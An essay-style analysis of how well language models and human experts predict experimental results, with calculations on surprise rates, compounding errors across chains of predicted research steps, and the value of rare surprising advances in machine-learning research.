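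Economists have done better as a group. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts to forecast how hard people would work at a task under 15 different incentives. The average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Neither citations nor academic rank was related to accuracy. In their companion paper, *What Motivates Effort?*, a sizeable share of the 208 experts expected effects that did not appear, including crowd-out (payment weakening people's own motivation), so a result can surprise many economists even when their average forecast is accurate.

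The experts predicted better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the incentives by effectiveness. This matters because choosing which experiment to run depends mostly on the ranking.

Language models also predict human behaviour fairly well. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues compared GPT-4's predictions with 476 effects from 70 survey experiments and found a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as that of human forecasters. Squaring the correlation gives an R² of about 0.72, compared with 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5 on changes to machine-learning programs. Bansal and colleagues cite the 2026 *Nature* version as evidence that language models overestimate the size of such effects.

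How well a result can be predicted depends heavily on the type of effect. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) replaced the human participants in 156 published experiments with three language models. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects, in which one factor changes an outcome, but only 46% to 63% of interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Much of machine-learning research concerns interactions, such as whether an optimizer that helps a small model also helps a large one.

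### A range for machine learning

A forecaster's surprise rate can be lower than her error rate, because a wrong prediction leads to surprise only if she was confident in it. Opus 5.5 predicted the wrong direction for 18% of the changes in Bansal and colleagues' test, but it may have assigned low confidence to many of those predictions. With a threshold of 10%, a result is surprising if the forecaster gave it a probability of 10% or less. If a well-calibrated forecaster is at least 90% sure of the direction of 40% of the changes, she will be wrong about at most a tenth of those. Her surprise rate will therefore be at most 4%. An overconfident forecaster would have a higher surprise rate, but never higher than her error rate.

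How often the size of a change is surprising depends on how large an error counts as a surprise. An R² of 0.49 means that even after the best rescaling of the predictions, their errors have a standard deviation about 0.71 times that of the actual changes. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 16% of them will exceed one standard deviation of the changes, 3.6% will exceed one and a half, and 0.5% will exceed two.

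The rate also depends on who is predicting. In a contest to predict which requests for free pizza succeed, one change to the program added information about whether the giver's username was known. The score rose by 2.75 standard deviations. Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of 2.96, and Kimi K3 a fall of 0.54. Among the models that proposed changes, Claude Fable 5.1 failed about 14% of the time when it tried to raise or lower a score, compared with 27% for GPT-6 Astra and 38% for Kimi K3.

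Likewise, a reader who believes every published claim will be surprised far more often than a sceptic who knows how often Raff failed to reproduce published claims.

For routine variations on known methods, this evidence seems compatible with a surprise rate of 1% to 10%, assuming a surprise threshold of 10% and a good, reasonably calibrated predictor. That range is a judgment, because the rate hasn't been reported directly for any of the large tests. The evidence is much weaker for new kinds of experiment. The biologists' results suggest the rate could be anywhere from a few percent to about half, and it could be higher or lower in machine learning than in biology. There is no rate to estimate for effects that nobody has imagined, because no one could have stated a probability for them.

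### Building one prediction on another

A surprise rate of a few percent may sound low enough to replace many experiments with predictions. But research is a sequence, in which each result affects what researchers try next. Suppose that each prediction is right with probability q if the ones before it were right. Then the chance that k predictions in a row are all right is

q × q × … × q = q^k.

| Chance that each prediction is right | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
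|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The first row uses Opus 5.5's accuracy on direction. At that accuracy, a chain of four predictions is more likely than not to contain an error. At 95% accuracy, 60% of ten-step chains are entirely right.

Nobody has measured the accuracy of such a chain of predictions, and it could be lower than the first row implies. Some changes in Bansal and colleagues' test built on earlier changes, but someone had already run the earlier ones, and the predictor was given the resulting code and its real score. In a chain of pure predictions, it would have only its own guesses. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help decide which experiments to run but cannot yet replace the experiments, and they leave sequences of ideas to future work.

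The formula assumes that an error at one step is unrelated to errors at the others. If errors cluster in certain projects, more chains are correct at every step. Suppose a predictor is right 98% of the time in the half of research projects whose subject it understands, and 66% of the time in the other half. Its average accuracy is still 82%, but its chance of getting five steps right is 90% in the first half and 13% in the second. The average chance is 51%, compared with 37% if its accuracy were 82% everywhere. But the projects with errors then tend to contain several each. A second model may not catch them, because it has probably learned from the same papers.

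The damage also depends on how an error affects later steps. If only a quarter of errors make later steps wrong, the chance of a harmful error at each step falls from 18% to 4.5%, and 79% of five-step chains reach a sound conclusion. Many routine errors are probably harmless. A large share of the changes in Bansal and colleagues' test hardly affected the score, so getting their direction wrong would do little harm. Other errors affect a lot of later work. Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how fast to increase model size was wrong, and for about two years several companies planned their largest training runs in line with it.

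Running some of the experiments limits how many later steps an error can affect. Suppose a laboratory runs a randomly chosen third of the steps and corrects any errors it finds. The error rate falls to 12% per step, and the chance that all five steps are right rises from 37% to 53%. That chance would rise much further if the laboratory could pick out the predictions most likely to be wrong. In the tests on natural science, human experts could identify these predictions, but language models could not do so reliably.

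Wang and colleagues describe research agents that already alternate between predicting results and verifying them. One of them, ForeAgent, uses predictions to compare candidate solutions before running any. If a real experiment after five predicted steps gives the wrong result, it may be unclear which step failed. An agent can find the first error in at most three more runs by testing the middle of the chain and repeating this on the half that contains the error, as long as the error's effect is visible at every later step.

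An unreliable experiment is a poor check on a prediction. Jaffe and Sherburn report that the most successful human researchers in their benchmark first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. A model that works this way may confirm a wrong prediction by luck, then build on it with more confidence than before.

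### Whether rare surprises carry most of the progress

These calculations treat all predictions as equally important. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas. Ninety-five would each improve its models by 1 unit, and the other five, which look hopeless, would each improve them by 100. A predictor that judges the 95 correctly and dismisses the five is right 95% of the time, but a laboratory that followed it would miss 500 of a possible 595 units of improvement, or 84%. If the laboratory tests only the ideas the predictor accepts, every prediction it checks will turn out to be correct.

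Several cases support the view that rare surprises account for most progress. A predictor trained on the literature would probably have favoured hand-designed features in 2012, and might well have preferred process rewards in 2024. Anyone who followed either prediction would have missed one of the most important results of its decade. Jaffe and Sherburn also cite forecasts in which AI research keeps accelerating only if models can propose novel ideas as well as optimize existing ones.

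Abrupt gains from scale alone also support this view. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition, where GPT-3's accuracy rose from 8% with 13 billion parameters to 80% with 175 billion.

Some researchers who had not expected double descent or grokking still argue that neither has done much to improve the abilities of leading systems. Large language models usually don't fit their training text exactly, so double descent has little relevance to them. Surprises can also be disappointments, as with capsule networks. Expecting more surprises is therefore a reason to be less certain about when an advance will come, which could be earlier or later than predicted, rather than a reason to expect it sooner.

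On this view, the trends that mattered most were smooth. Ganguli and colleagues write that scaling laws made developing large models less like trial and error and more like engineering, and made investing in them less risky. They compare abilities on single tasks to daily weather and general performance to seasonal averages, which are much easier to predict.

Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark further supports this view. When Opus 5.5 chose the experiments, it reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half the computing, an advantage of 2.3 times (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It did so without inventing a new component. But the tasks suited that kind of work because they had quick, clear scores and ran on a single graphics chip. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if further gains require novel ideas.

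The weather comparison works only if no single storm can bring more rain than the rest of the year. Otherwise, annual rainfall would be as hard to predict as that storm. We can't use a scaling law to tell whether a single advance could dominate AI progress in the same way, because the law describes what happens when people enlarge a model without changing the method. AlexNet and o1 changed the method, and both produced large jumps.

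Grokking and double descent are also weaker evidence than they seem that surprising results have little practical use. Such results are famous because they are strange, so many of them would be expected to have little use. A better test would be to count how many of the advances that leading systems depend on surprised people. Learned visual features, in-context learning and reasoning learned from outcome rewards all did, though they usually surprised the teams that ran the experiments, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 team, much less. A predictor that reproduced the field's majority opinion would have been much more likely to reject these experiments than one that reasoned as those teams did.

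A laboratory can avoid rejecting worthwhile experiments that will probably fail by asking forecasters for probabilities and weighing them against the possible gain. If an experiment costs $1,000 and has a 2% chance of gaining $100,000, its expected gain is $2,000 and it is worth running, even though a prediction that it will fail would be right 98% of the time. This method requires probabilities that are accurate near zero, where forecasters have the least experience.

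The laboratory could check whether those probabilities are too low by running a random sample of the ideas it rejected using its predictor, but the sample would have to be large. If 1 in 100 rejected ideas would have been a major advance, a sample of 50 has only a 39% chance of containing one. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the laboratory would need to run about 300 of the rejected experiments.
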